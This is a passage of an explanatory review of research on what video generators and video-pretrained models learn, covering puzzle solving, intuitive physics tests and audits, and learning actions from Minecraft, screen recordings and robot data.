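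Google's software has a language model rewrite each prompt before the video generator receives it, so the language model may have solved some of the tasks. Wiedemer and colleagues think this is likely for the Sudoku puzzles. To test this explanation on other tasks, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro alone the starting images for mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, and it could not solve them reliably. The video generator therefore probably solved the mazes itself, but it is unclear which of the two models solved many of the other tasks.

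The model scored 0.74 on segmentation when the prompt asked for the background to fade to green, and 0.66 when it asked for white. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that green worked better because the training data included many videos filmed in front of green screens.

The same reasoning casts doubt on calling Veo 3 "untrained" on these tasks. The web contains maze games, Sudoku tutorials and demonstrations of image-editing software, and people outside Google can't check how much of this was in the training data. Even if the developers never set out to teach the model mazes, it may have been trained on thousands of them. This hardly matters for AI safety, since an ability learned from examples the developers overlooked is still unplanned. It matters more for predicting whether the model could solve a new kind of puzzle.

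### A less favourable test of the same model

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the same preview version of Veo 3 in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* and came to a more negative conclusion. Their test, MME-CoF, has 59 prompts in 12 categories, including geometry, charts, medical images and clicking on computer screens. Each model made six videos per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded every video from 0 to 4 on five criteria. OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average score, 1.72, and Veo 3 averaged 1.45.

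The two generators scored lowest on following instructions, at 0.59 for Sora 2 and 0.54 for Veo 3. The videos often looked plausible but ignored the task. When a prompt required handling a particular cucumber, Veo 3 produced a new one. In geometry tasks it tended to draw symmetrical or familiar shapes instead of the lines the prompt described. It could follow a short path with few branches, but it took wrong turns or jumped on longer ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models are "not yet reliable" as zero-shot reasoners and could be more useful alongside a separate reasoning model.

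Much of the disagreement with Wiedemer and colleagues comes from how the two groups scored the models. Wiedemer and colleagues checked whether any of ten tries produced a good solution, while Guo and colleagues measured how good a typical try was. A model that succeeds once in seven tries would usually do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Guo and colleagues also chose harder tasks, some of which need specialist knowledge.

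Their exact scores deserve little weight. With only 59 prompts and widely varying grades, the difference between Sora 2 and Veo 3 could easily be chance. The grader is another weakness. *Wan-R1* (2026), a study of maze videos, describes a vision-language model that gave a visibly flawed video a perfect score and wrote that it contained no glitches. The model had apparently relied on a recognizable maze and a figure moving towards the goal. Such a grader would be more likely to overrate bad videos than to underrate good ones, so this weakness would not explain the generators' low scores.

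### Video and language models on the same puzzles

Neither study shows what video pretraining contributes compared with text pretraining, because the models differ in size, cost and much else. In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) compared CogVideoX1.5, a video generator with 5 billion weights, to a more closely matched language model, Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion. They kept both models' original weights fixed and trained only small sets of added weights on examples of each puzzle. If a model needs few examples to learn a new puzzle, its pretraining has probably taught it something relevant.

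All the puzzles used grids. The language model received each grid as text and had to write out the solved grid. The video model received a picture of the grid and had to produce a short video that switches halfway from the puzzle to the solution. The researchers gave it no intermediate steps, to avoid hinting at a method.

The best-known puzzles came from ARC-AGI, a test in which each task shows two to five examples of a grid before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. With two attempts per grid, the video model solved 16.75% of the tasks and the language model 8.00%. Without this training, much larger language models did better than the video model. With one attempt, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, each solved 21%, compared with 12.5% for the video model.

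The difference was larger when the task was to connect two points in a grid by a short route. After 100 training examples, the video model drew a continuous path 87% of the time and the language model 20.5%. After 3,000 examples the figures were 99% and 79.5%. The video model also learned Sudoku, Connect 4 and the number puzzle Hitori from fewer examples. The exception was chess, where the language model was better at finding a move that gives checkmate, probably because people have written so much about the game.

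The chess result fits Levine's argument, since a model that copies human thought should do best where people have written their thoughts down. Results on the other puzzles show that video pretraining also teaches models something useful for solving problems, at least those with a spatial layout.

It is harder to say how much of the advantage comes from video pretraining, because the two models also received the puzzles in different formats. Writing a grid as a string of text puts a whole row of other squares between two squares that touch vertically in a picture. Acuaviva and colleagues also tested cellular automata, in which simple rules determine how a pattern of cells changes at each step. The two models did about equally well when the cells formed a single row, where text keeps neighbours together, but the video model needed far fewer examples when the cells formed a two-dimensional grid.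 This suggests that part of its advantage came from receiving the puzzle as a picture.

### Training video generators to solve puzzles

In 2026 several groups trained video generators on such tasks directly. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), the largest collection of material for this, contains about a million program-generated clips that show correct solutions to puzzles. Its test, scored by fixed rules, has 50 kinds of task that occur in the training clips and 50 that don't. Training on more clips improved an open model called Wan2.2 on both halves of the test, so some of what it learned carried over to new tasks, but the improvement levelled off well below human performance. The leading commercial generators, including Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, also fell far short of people.

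One possible reason is that training a model to imitate solutions barely penalizes some rule violations. If a video shows a dot cutting across one thin wall, almost every pixel still matches the correct solution, so the error has little effect on the training loss. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, therefore added reinforcement learning with a program that checks the rules. For mazes, the program multiplied a score for connecting the start to the goal by a score for not crossing walls. A path that scores 1 for reaching the goal but only 0.2 for walls gets 0.2, whereas an average would give it 0.6.

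On harder puzzles, nearly every attempt fails at first. If all the attempts score zero, there is no better one to reinforce in training, so Zhu and colleagues gave partial credit. In Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, a video earned points for every legal move and every box in the right place.

| | Mazes | FlowFree | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
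| Veo 3.1 | 26.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on solution videos | 66.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| With reinforcement learning added | 72.2% | 7.9% | 6.1% |

FlowFree requires joining pairs of coloured dots with lines that fill the grid without crossing. On the mazes, training on solution videos had already produced most of the gain over the untrained commercial models, and more of it would have reached 69.0% without any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the success rates on the other two puzzles, but those rates stayed very low. These results are evidence about what puzzle training can achieve, and we can learn little from them about web data.

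### Learning from agreement between videos

The newest results do bear on web data, because the training used no correct answers. In *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had MiniMax-H3, a Chinese model with 33 billion weights, make ten videos for each problem. A program extracted the answer from each video, such as the path through a maze, and looked for an answer that many of the videos shared.

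In one task, the model had to mark an object of a given shape and colour, or leave the picture unchanged if the object was missing. It found the object 96.2% of the time when it was there. When it was missing, the model almost always marked something anyway, and sometimes painted in the missing object first. These false marks landed in different places from one video to the next, so the same denoising that let the chess models outplay the players they learned from also worked here. Accepting only a place that at least nine of the ten videos had marked raised accuracy from 48.4% to 98.7%.

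Ni and colleagues then trained the model on the answers its videos had agreed on, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded matching those answers. After this training, a single video was enough. The mazes were grids of up to 6×6 squares with holes to avoid.

| | Finding an object | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one video | 48.4% | 59.1% |
| Original model, vote of ten videos | 98.7% | 82.2% |
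| After fine-tuning, one video | 78.2% | 66.1% |
| After reinforcement learning as well, one video | 99.1% | 95.6% |

On mazes, the trained model did better with one video than the original model had with a vote among ten. Presumably it learned from the mazes where its answers agreed and applied this to mazes where they had differed. It also solved 81% of larger mazes (7×7 and 8×8), which it had not trained on. Training on the correct answers instead of the ones its videos agreed on would have raised the maze score only from 95.6% to 98.9%.

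Most of the ability must therefore have been in the model before this training began, but how it got there is less certain. Mazes had become a popular test for video generators by the time MiniMax released H3, and its developers may have trained it on puzzle videos. Ni and colleagues also contributed to the result by choosing the problems and writing the programs that extracted the answers. For the object task, they made extra training pictures by recolouring the target so that the picture no longer contained it. Still, their training raised the model's score from 59% to 96% without showing it a solved maze, so a safety test that relied on prompts alone would have underestimated the model.

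The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that video generators reason frame by frame. These models remove noise from all the frames together. Ni and colleagues stopped the process after 20 of its 49 steps and got nearly the same answers as a full run. The model had evidently determined a complete path early and used the remaining steps for its appearance.

People would find most of these puzzles easy, and none of the results in these studies is superhuman. In the BabyVision test, adults solved 95% of the mazes. H3 scored 95.6% on different and probably simpler mazes, so its score doesn't show that it has caught up with adults.

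Agreement among the videos also stops being useful when they share an error. Ni and colleagues asked for the outline of an object described in words, such as the luggage in front of a certain person. Even when all ten videos coloured a pixel, it belonged to the object only 64.6% of the time. Training still raised the average overlap with the correct outline from 0.40 to 0.58, slightly above the 0.56 of a specialized model.

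## How much physics models learn from video

Most web video shows things that fall, roll, pour or collide, so a model that predicts footage has plenty of opportunity to learn how objects move. How much it has learned depends on what we test, and many tests mix three different abilities: producing motion that looks plausible, recognizing that an event is impossible (for example, when a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out), and obeying a physical law in conditions that the training data didn't cover, such as gravity on the Moon.

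A model can have one of these abilities without the others. *PHYSWEEP* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives the example of a ball that falls along a smooth arc at the wrong rate, which a viewer would accept. A ball dropped from 1.25 metres lands after about half a second. If a generated video showed it landing after 0.6 seconds, few people would notice, but the simulated gravity would be almost 30% too weak. A model may also detect impossible events without being able to generate video.

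### Simulated balls inside and outside the training range

Researchers need to know which cases a model trained on to tell whether it has learned a physical law, and developers of commercial generators rarely disclose that. Kang, Yue and colleagues therefore trained their own video generators from scratch on simulated clips for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). The clips showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball setting off horizontally and falling. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. A program then compared the balls' speeds in the generated clip with those in the simulator.

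Inside the range of speeds and sizes used in training, the results were nearly perfect. The ball at constant speed follows a very simple law, since it only has to keep moving as it did in the first three frames. For this ball, a model with 310 million weights and 3 million training clips had an average speed error of 0.012. Even a correct clip gets an error of 0.010, because the measuring program is slightly imprecise. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. A smaller model's error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

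Further experiments suggest that the models were instead copying similar training clips. Kang and colleagues trained a model on balls that moved right at speeds between 2.5 and 4, then gave it slower balls. It tended to speed them up towards the range it had trained on. When the training clips also included mirror images, in which the balls moved left, some slow balls that started out moving right suddenly turned round, contrary to the laws of motion. The researchers think the model copied a mirrored clip because it was the closest match.

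Models also matched new cases to training examples by appearance. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls right after the given frames, in all 1,400 test cases. In similar comparisons, models relied on colour more than size, size more than speed, and speed more than shape. Kang and colleagues suggest that this may be why video generators often fail to keep an object's shape constant.

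The models were much better at filling gaps between training cases than at going beyond them. If the training clips contained only very slow and very fast balls, medium-speed balls drifted towards one of those speeds, but the models mostly got them right once the gap between the training speeds was small enough. In collisions, the models also made only small errors on unfamiliar pairs of speeds if familiar pairs surrounded them, but large errors on pairs outside the range of the training data.

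Results for new combinations of familiar objects were in between. The researchers tested these with busier scenes, in which a ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as jars and bars, fell and knocked into each other. People judged 67% of the videos of new combinations physically wrong when a model had trained on only six of the 70 possible combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The model trained on 60 also saw ten times as many clips, which may explain some of the improvement. But the model trained on six got only 3% of scenes wrong when the combinations were familiar, which suggests that its training data mainly lacked variety.

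### What this implies for models trained on web video

Web video covers far more speeds, materials and situations than clips of coloured balls. Most everyday scenes that users request probably fall between cases in the training data, where even the small models did well. A generator could therefore produce convincing motion in nearly all of these scenes without having learned any general physical law, so realistic videos of them are weak evidence that it has learned one.

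The study doesn't show that large web-trained models must work by copying the nearest training example. Its models had at most 456 million weights and trained on only a few kinds of simulated clip. If every ball in the data moves at a speed between 2.5 and 4, the rule "balls keep their speed" fits the data no better than "balls keep their speed if it is between 2.5 and 4". A model trained on footage of thousands of kinds of moving object is more likely to learn the general rule, though it may not.

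Even a very wide range of training videos has limits. If just six features of a scene mattered, such as speed, friction and camera angle, and each had ten levels, there would be a million combinations. Real scenes vary continuously and in many more ways, which is why Kang and colleagues consider video much harder to cover than text. Their results support collecting more varied clips rather than just more clips.

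### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists study what infants expect of objects by showing them a possible and an impossible event and timing how long they look at each. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this method for V-JEPA, the predecessor of Meta's V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA learns from natural videos in the same way as its successor, by predicting summaries of hidden parts. For the test, it receives the start of a video and predicts the summary of the next frames. The researchers then compare this with the summary of what actually follows:

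surprise = |predicted summary − actual summary|

Suppose a summary had only two numbers, and the model predicted (0.8, 0.3) for the moment when a ball should come out from behind a screen. If the ball appears and the actual summary is (0.7, 0.3), the surprise is 0.1. If the ball has vanished and the summary is (0.1, 0.3), the surprise is 0.7. Each pair has one possible video and one impossible video, and the model passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%. The model has not been trained to tell possible events from impossible ones.

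V-JEPA picked the impossible video 98% of the time on the IntPhys test, but only 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. A model that predicts pixels and two vision-language models did only slightly better than untrained networks. All these scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the context length at which each model scored best on each property.

V-JEPA's success was mostly limited to objects that vanish, change shape or jump from one place to another. A smaller version of the model did not clearly beat untrained networks at judging collisions or whether one solid object can pass through another. Garrido and colleagues offer several explanations. The model processes only three or four seconds at a time, and contact between objects may be too rare in its training videos. Learning how objects interact may also require handling them, which would fit the fact that video doesn't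 record forces.

This is unusually clear evidence of what video pretraining can teach, because the models had no later training and the researchers could vary the data. A version trained on only 128 hours of distinct instructional videos, repeated many times, still scored above 70% on every property in that comparison. A surprisingly small amount of ordinary footage was therefore enough to teach some basic expectations about objects. A version trained on short clips of single movements, such as throwing or uncovering something, scored close to chance.

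### The same kind of test with people

On a private part of IntPhys, V-JEPA did as well as or better than people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The participants were not specialists and the scenes were simple, so this is not a superhuman result, and a harder test soon showed its limits.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,416 photorealistic videos with more varied scenes, objects hidden for longer and, in many cases, a moving camera. Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or rolls straight on. The ball can't roll straight through the brick, or change course when there is no brick. Because each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, a model can't pass by learning which movements look odd.

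| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The human figures are majority votes among three viewers, which remove some individual mistakes. If the viewers erred independently, each needed to be right only about 89% of the time for the vote to be right 96.4% of the time. The models had an advantage too, because the researchers ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result for the main set. The gap is far too large for either choice to change the conclusion that these models did clearly worse than ordinary people. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

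### Physics-IQ and its audit

A model can detect an impossible event with only a comparison, but a video generator has to produce the right event. Physics-IQ, a widely used test, compares generated videos with films of real experiments. It covers 66 experiments, such as falling dominoes, each filmed from three angles for eight seconds. The model receives a description and either the frame at the three-second mark or the footage up to it, then generates the remaining five seconds. Three of the four measures compare where, when and how much things move, and the fourth compares pixels.

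No generated video could match a film exactly, because even the same experiment comes out a little differently each time. Physics-IQ therefore uses the similarity between two real takes of each experiment as its upper limit. This limit is sensible, but it isn't a human score, since people can't produce five seconds of footage from memory. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model knows less physics than a person.

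In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the test and revised 57.6% of its 198 samples. Two of the auditors had helped create the original. In 34.8% of samples, the description was unclear or wrong. One described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate the ball's speed, so more than one outcome was possible. In 29.8%, the video contained movement unrelated to the experiment, and models lost points for failing to predict it.

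The audit also changed the scoring to average the percentages from each experiment, where the original method added up all the overlaps before dividing. Suppose two takes of one experiment overlap by 0.9 and a generated video overlaps with the first take by 0.45, while in another experiment both figures are 0.3. The model reaches 50% of the limit in the first experiment and 100% in the second, so its average is 75%. The original method gives 0.75/1.2, or 62.5%. The correction raised scores but left the ranking unchanged.

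The other corrections did change the ranking. Of the 15 pairs among the six models, four swapped places. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, behind Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo-1.5, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. Better prompts raised the scores of every model except Wan 2.2. Sora 2, which had often moved the camera when the camera should have stayed still, gained the most. Sora 2 also did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so a published score for a commercial model may not describe the version that people use later. Small differences on the original test appear to be poor evidence that one model has learned more physics than another.

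### Measuring the laws themselves

A generated video can differ from real footage and still be physically correct, for example if a ball starts a little faster. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether quantities in the video had the right relation to each other. They gave eight video generators 40 tasks, including pendulums, melting ice, light beams and magnets. Each generator made four videos per task, for a total of 1,280.

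In one task, a model has to show an object thrown at 45 degrees that lands at the height it started from. At this angle, the horizontal and vertical parts of the launch speed v are equal, at v/√2 each. With gravity g, the object reaches its highest point after a time of v/(√2 g), and its height there is

H = (v/√2)² / 2g = v²/4g

It takes equally long to come down, so the horizontal distance it covers is

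R = (v/√2) × 2v/(√2 g) = v²/g

Dividing one by the other gives H/R = 1/4. Speed and gravity cancel out, so the ratio should be the same for a gentle toss and a cannonball, on Earth or on the Moon, as long as air resistance is negligible. The scale of the picture also cancels out, so an object that lands 400 pixels away should have risen 100 pixels. A program can check this without the intended size of anything in the scene.

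The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.89. The lowest score was 18.81. Results varied enormously from task to task:

| Task | Best model | Lowest model |
|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 99.0 | 93.1 |
| Charged spheres that repel each other | 98.3 | 10.9 |
| Reflection of light | 96.2 | 0.0 |
| Projectile motion | 39.0 | 0.0 |
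| Free fall | 34.5 | 18.0 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | 15.0 | 0.0 |

The models did best on connected vessels, where a nearly still picture can be correct. On free fall, one of the most common motions in video, the average score was only 26.6, although every video showed a recognizable fall. We would expect this from models that have learned what falling looks like but not how fast falling objects speed up.

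Low scores on other tasks are harder to interpret, because they combine bad physics with videos that don't show the experiment properly. A vision-language model rated each video for consistency from 0 to 100. The total was 15% of this rating plus 85% of the physics score, but the physics score counted only if the rating was at least 80. A video with perfect physics would therefore score 97 with a rating of 80 but about 12 with a rating of 79. On the hardest ten tasks, only 57% of videos reached 80. The physics measurements seem sound, since correct computer animations averaged 97.5.

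A score of 57.76 is far from perfect physics, but we can't tell from it whether the model is better or worse than people, because people rated some of the generated videos but didn't have to predict the outcomes. Many people would probably fail to predict that when floating ice with a stone inside it melts, the stone sinks and the water level falls.

### Asking for different physics

Researchers can also give web-trained generators the kind of test that Kang and colleagues' small models failed, because a prompt can describe conditions that few people have filmed. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten generators everyday scenes, such as a book sliding into a can, and specified the gravity, friction or starting speed. They then simulated each scene with many values of that quantity to find which one best matched the generated motion.

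The gravity in the videos barely depended on the gravity in the prompt. Within each scene, the correlation between the two was between −0.13 and 0.16 for all ten models, compared with 0.77 for correct videos. When prompted for the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 m/s², MiniMax-H3 produced motion that matched 11.8 m/s², more than Earth's 9.8 m/s².

The researchers also used pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, a faster book tips a can onto a shelf and a slower one doesn't. A model that always shows the can tipping is right half the time without having learned how speed affects the outcome. MiniMax-H3 predicted 67% to 70% of single outcomes correctly near such a turning point, but it got both outcomes in a pair right only 19% to 23% of the time. A version of Wan2.2 had the best result for pairs, at 42%.

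Khanbayov and Kurban found that gravity varied with the seed, the number that determines the random noise from which a video starts, in two of the three older, open generators they tested. With CogVideoX, the strength of gravity depended on the seed and hardly at all on the request. Each seed had its own fixed, wrong gravity, which someone averaging over many seeds would mistake for ordinary variation around a typical value. The test scenes were very plain drawings, so the effect may be weaker in realistic videos.

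These failures don't prove that the models lack the physics. Video captions rarely state the strength of gravity, so a model has little chance to learn what "1.6 m/s²" should look like. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on videos from a set of 72,000 simulated ones with stated values, its errors fell even for kinds of interaction it had not trained on. Incomplete captions therefore seem to be part of the problem, as they were for counting.

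### Whether models contain more physics than their videos show

Researchers can look for this knowledge inside the models. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three open video generators backwards, from finished video towards noise, on IntPhys and InfLevel videos of physically possible and impossible events. They recorded the models' internal numbers during this process, then trained a probe to tell from those numbers whether the event was possible.

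The probe was right 81.3% of the time on average with the smallest generator, which has 1.3 billion weights, and 71.4% with a version of V-JEPA 2. It did no better than chance when it received only the compressed video codes that go into the generator, so the generator must compute something relevant itself. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for quantities such as the motion of simulated objects. Training a model to remove noise can therefore teach it to register physical violations, even though it never has to classify anything.

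It is less clear that the models know the laws of physics. The probes were trained on labelled examples, which the surprise measure does not use. Esmati and colleagues could also read a ball's starting speed almost perfectly from the model's internal numbers, but the model had received the whole video, so it only had to detect the motion, not predict it.

They also added noise to one part of a generator at a time while it was making a video. This made the results less plausible, mostly when the noise was added near the start of the network, but the probe worked best on later parts. Information that is easy to read from part of a network may therefore not be what steers the video. The researchers used their own probes to judge plausibility, and they call the evidence for learned laws mainly correlational.

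A generated video may also fail for reasons other than missing physics. *Apple-π* (2026) tries to separate these causes by testing whether a video model can read the labels in a scene, choose the right formula and produce the right motion. The best video model, Seedance 2.0, averaged 0.473 out of 1. One version of Wan2.2 scored 0.92 for reading the labels, 0.20 for motion and almost zero for the formula. The model had to write the formula inside a video, so its formula score may reflect trouble producing legible text as much as poor physics.

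Fine-tuning gives the most striking evidence of hidden potential. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six web-trained video generators on a scene in which an earthquake shakes a ceiling with a lamp hanging from it. Before fine-tuning, none produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. The researchers then trained small sets of added weights on 5,206 simulated videos, with no reward for obeying any physical law.

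To see what the models had learned, they released the lamp from different angles without an earthquake. A real pendulum takes slightly longer over a wide swing than over a narrow one. For a starting angle θ in radians, the time for one full swing is roughly

T ≈ T₀ × (1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is the time for a very small swing. From 10 to 60 degrees, the time increases by about 7%. Such effects made up less than 1% of the motion in the training videos (measured by squared displacement), yet five of the six models reproduced the increase if they first received two seconds of a correct swing.

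From a single picture, only Wan2.2 generated a correct swing, and only with three of four seeds. In HunyuanVideo's output, the lamp stayed motionless in mid-air at 60 degrees, although the same model continued the swing correctly when given two seconds of footage.

The simulated videos obeyed the law too, so the models may have learned it from them rather than from web video. Giving the same training to a network without any pretraining would help settle this. Either way, models that couldn't simulate a swinging lamp did so fairly accurately after a modest amount of extra training. But when the researchers extended the work to a rocking block, the models learned sustained motion better than the brief moments of impact.

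## Learning to act by watching people: robots and computer use

Web video doesn't record the actions behind what it shows, which is a serious obstacle for models that have to act. Even a video model that predicted physics perfectly would lack this information. A clip of someone pouring tea shows the pot tilting, but a robot needs a command for each of its joints, and it usually has a gripper instead of a hand. Similarly, a screen recording may show a paragraph disappearing without showing whether the user pressed a key or used a menu.

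Researchers have tried three main ways to get around the missing-action problem. They can train a second model to infer the actions, then have an agent copy them. They can train a model to predict how scenes change, add some robot recordings to teach it what each command does, and let the robot use it to plan. Or they can train a model on human video and robot recordings together, hoping that skills carry over from people to the robot.

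### Inferring the missing actions in Minecraft

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, inferred players' actions from video on a large scale for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. They paid people to play while software recorded every key press and mouse movement, then used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model to label video with the player's actions. Labelling actions is much easier than playing, because the model can use later frames as well as earlier ones. If a tree trunk breaks, the player must have been holding down the attack button just before. On recordings it wasn't trained on, the model got 90.6% of key presses right.

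The researchers then gathered about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web. They removed footage with channel logos, players' faces or the wrong version of the game, which left about 70,000 hours. The labelling model inferred the player's actions in this footage. A playing model with 500 million weights then learned to predict the player's next action from the frames so far, much as a language model predicts the next token.

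Imitation alone produced a weak player. The model made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the paid players made 5.44. A crafting table is the workbench needed for most tools, and a proficient player can make one in about 50 seconds. Fine-tuning on recordings of people building a simple house multiplied the number of tables by 213, and the model also began to make stone tools. The amount of video mattered, since models trained on 5,000 hours or less made practically no crafting tables without fine-tuning.

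Reinforcement learning made the largest difference. Baker and colleagues rewarded the model for each item it obtained toward making a diamond pickaxe, over about 1.3 million ten-minute games, or 25 years of continuous play.

| Item | Model after reinforcement learning | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% of games | 57% |
| Diamonds | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

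The same reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing when it started from a model with random weights. To collect a log, a player must hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row. A model that presses it at random half the time would manage this about once in 10^18 attempts, so training would almost never have a success to reward. The model learned the basic behaviour from web video, and reinforcement learning then made it reliable enough that the model did better than its human comparison group at making iron pickaxes. That group consisted of proficient paid players, not the best in the world, so this isn't a superhuman result.

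### Computer use from screen recordings

Baker and colleagues suggested that their method would also suit ordinary computer use. Standard Intelligence, a small San Francisco company, tried this in 2026 with a model called FDM-1, which it describes in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*. The company trained a labelling model on 40,000 hours of paid recordings with known actions, then used it to label 11 million hours of video. That is about 275 hours of labelled video for each hour of paid recording, compared with about 36 in the Minecraft project. FDM-1 was trained on part of this collection. The company doesn't list its sources, but it points to the videos of film editing, coding livestreams and game playthroughs that people have put online over two decades.

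Some actions, such as copying a sentence, change nothing visible on the screen until later, when the person pastes it, perhaps minutes later. The labelling model therefore processes a whole stretch of video at once. It first fills in the actions with the highest probability, such as pressing K when a "K" appears, and then uses these to work out the rest. FDM-1 itself receives only what came before and predicts the next key press or mouse movement.

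Models trained on machine-made labels did better than models trained on the paid recordings at hitting targets with the mouse and handling on-screen controls, but improved more slowly at typing and verbal tasks. Standard Intelligence attributes the slower improvement to errors in the labels. This is plausible, since a slightly wrong mouse movement can still end on the right button, while one wrong key misspells a word.

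The clearest evidence that FDM-1 learned something general from the recordings comes from a driving test. After fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data, it steered a car round a block in San Francisco with the arrow keys. At the start of fine-tuning, it correctly predicted the driver's choice between left, right and no key 50% of the time. A model with the same video encoder but no pretraining on internet video did considerably worse. The 50% figure measures agreement with a driver's key presses, so it is little evidence of whether the car would be safe in traffic.

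Most other computer agents start from a vision-language model, which takes screenshots as input and often generates written reasoning before acting. FDM-1 did not start from a language model and generates no written reasoning. Standard Intelligence argues that screenshot-based agents can't do continuous work, such as shaping an object in a 3D design program, or keep track of more than a few seconds of activity. FDM-1's encoder fits about an hour and 40 minutes of video into a million tokens. The company says a typical vision-language model would fit only one minute into the same number of tokens.

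The argument is reasonable for continuous work, but the announcement offers only demonstrations and internal tests, with no score for comparing FDM-1 directly with language-model agents or people. Language-model agents also have the advantage of being able to draw on what people have written about a task. A model that has read the tax rules may fill in an unfamiliar form correctly, while FDM-1 would have to learn the rules from recordings and their transcripts.

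In one demonstration, FDM-1 found a bug in a mock banking app by trying as many unusual states of the program as it could. Software testers and attackers both use this technique, so the skill matters for security. A single example chosen by the developer doesn't show how often the model succeeds, but few developers would think to test for this skill in a model trained on people's screen recordings.

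A shortage of labelled recordings is unlikely to hold this approach back. In one of Baker and colleagues' smaller experiments, training the labelling model on more than around 100 hours of paid play brought little further benefit. open-world-agents' *Generalist IDM 1B*, a labelling model that anyone can download, learned from 267 hours of recordings of 29 PC games. Computing power is a bigger constraint. Standard Intelligence announced $75 million in funding in *A Brief Fundraising Update* to increase its computing power by several orders of magnitude.

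### Predicting a scene and planning towards a goal

A labelling model works well for computer use because the agent will use the same keys and mouse as the people in the video. Robots rarely have this advantage, since even a perfect record of a person's muscle movements wouldn't show how a two-fingered gripper should move. Meta's V-JEPA 2 avoids the problem by learning about scenes from web video and about actions from robot data.

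Assran and colleagues pretrained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then left its encoder unchanged and trained a second network, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The recordings show an arm on a table and include its position, orientation and gripper opening at each moment. The second network takes the encoder's summary of the current picture and a movement of the arm, and predicts the summary of the next picture. The recordings included failed attempts, and nobody had marked which attempts succeeded.

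To give the robot a task, the user supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner then looks for the movement a that minimizes

distance(a) = |predicted summary after a − summary of the goal picture|

Suppose a summary had only two numbers and the goal was (0.9, 0.1). If moving left should lead to (0.4, 0.3), its distance from the goal is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If moving right should lead to (0.8, 0.1), the distance is 0.1, so the robot moves right. In practice, the planner tries 800 random movements, keeps the best ones, and tries 800 more like them, for ten rounds. The arm then makes the resulting movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

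Assran and colleagues tested the planner in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy (a model that chooses a robot's actions) trained on more than a million robot recordings and then on the full collection from which the 62 hours came.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
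| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but the robot had some help. For the pick-and-place tasks, it received two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near the target, which showed it much of the plan. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, so the 18 movements of a pick-and-place trial required almost five minutes of computing. A person can move a cup across a table in a couple of seconds and hardly ever fails.

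### Using a video generator as the planner

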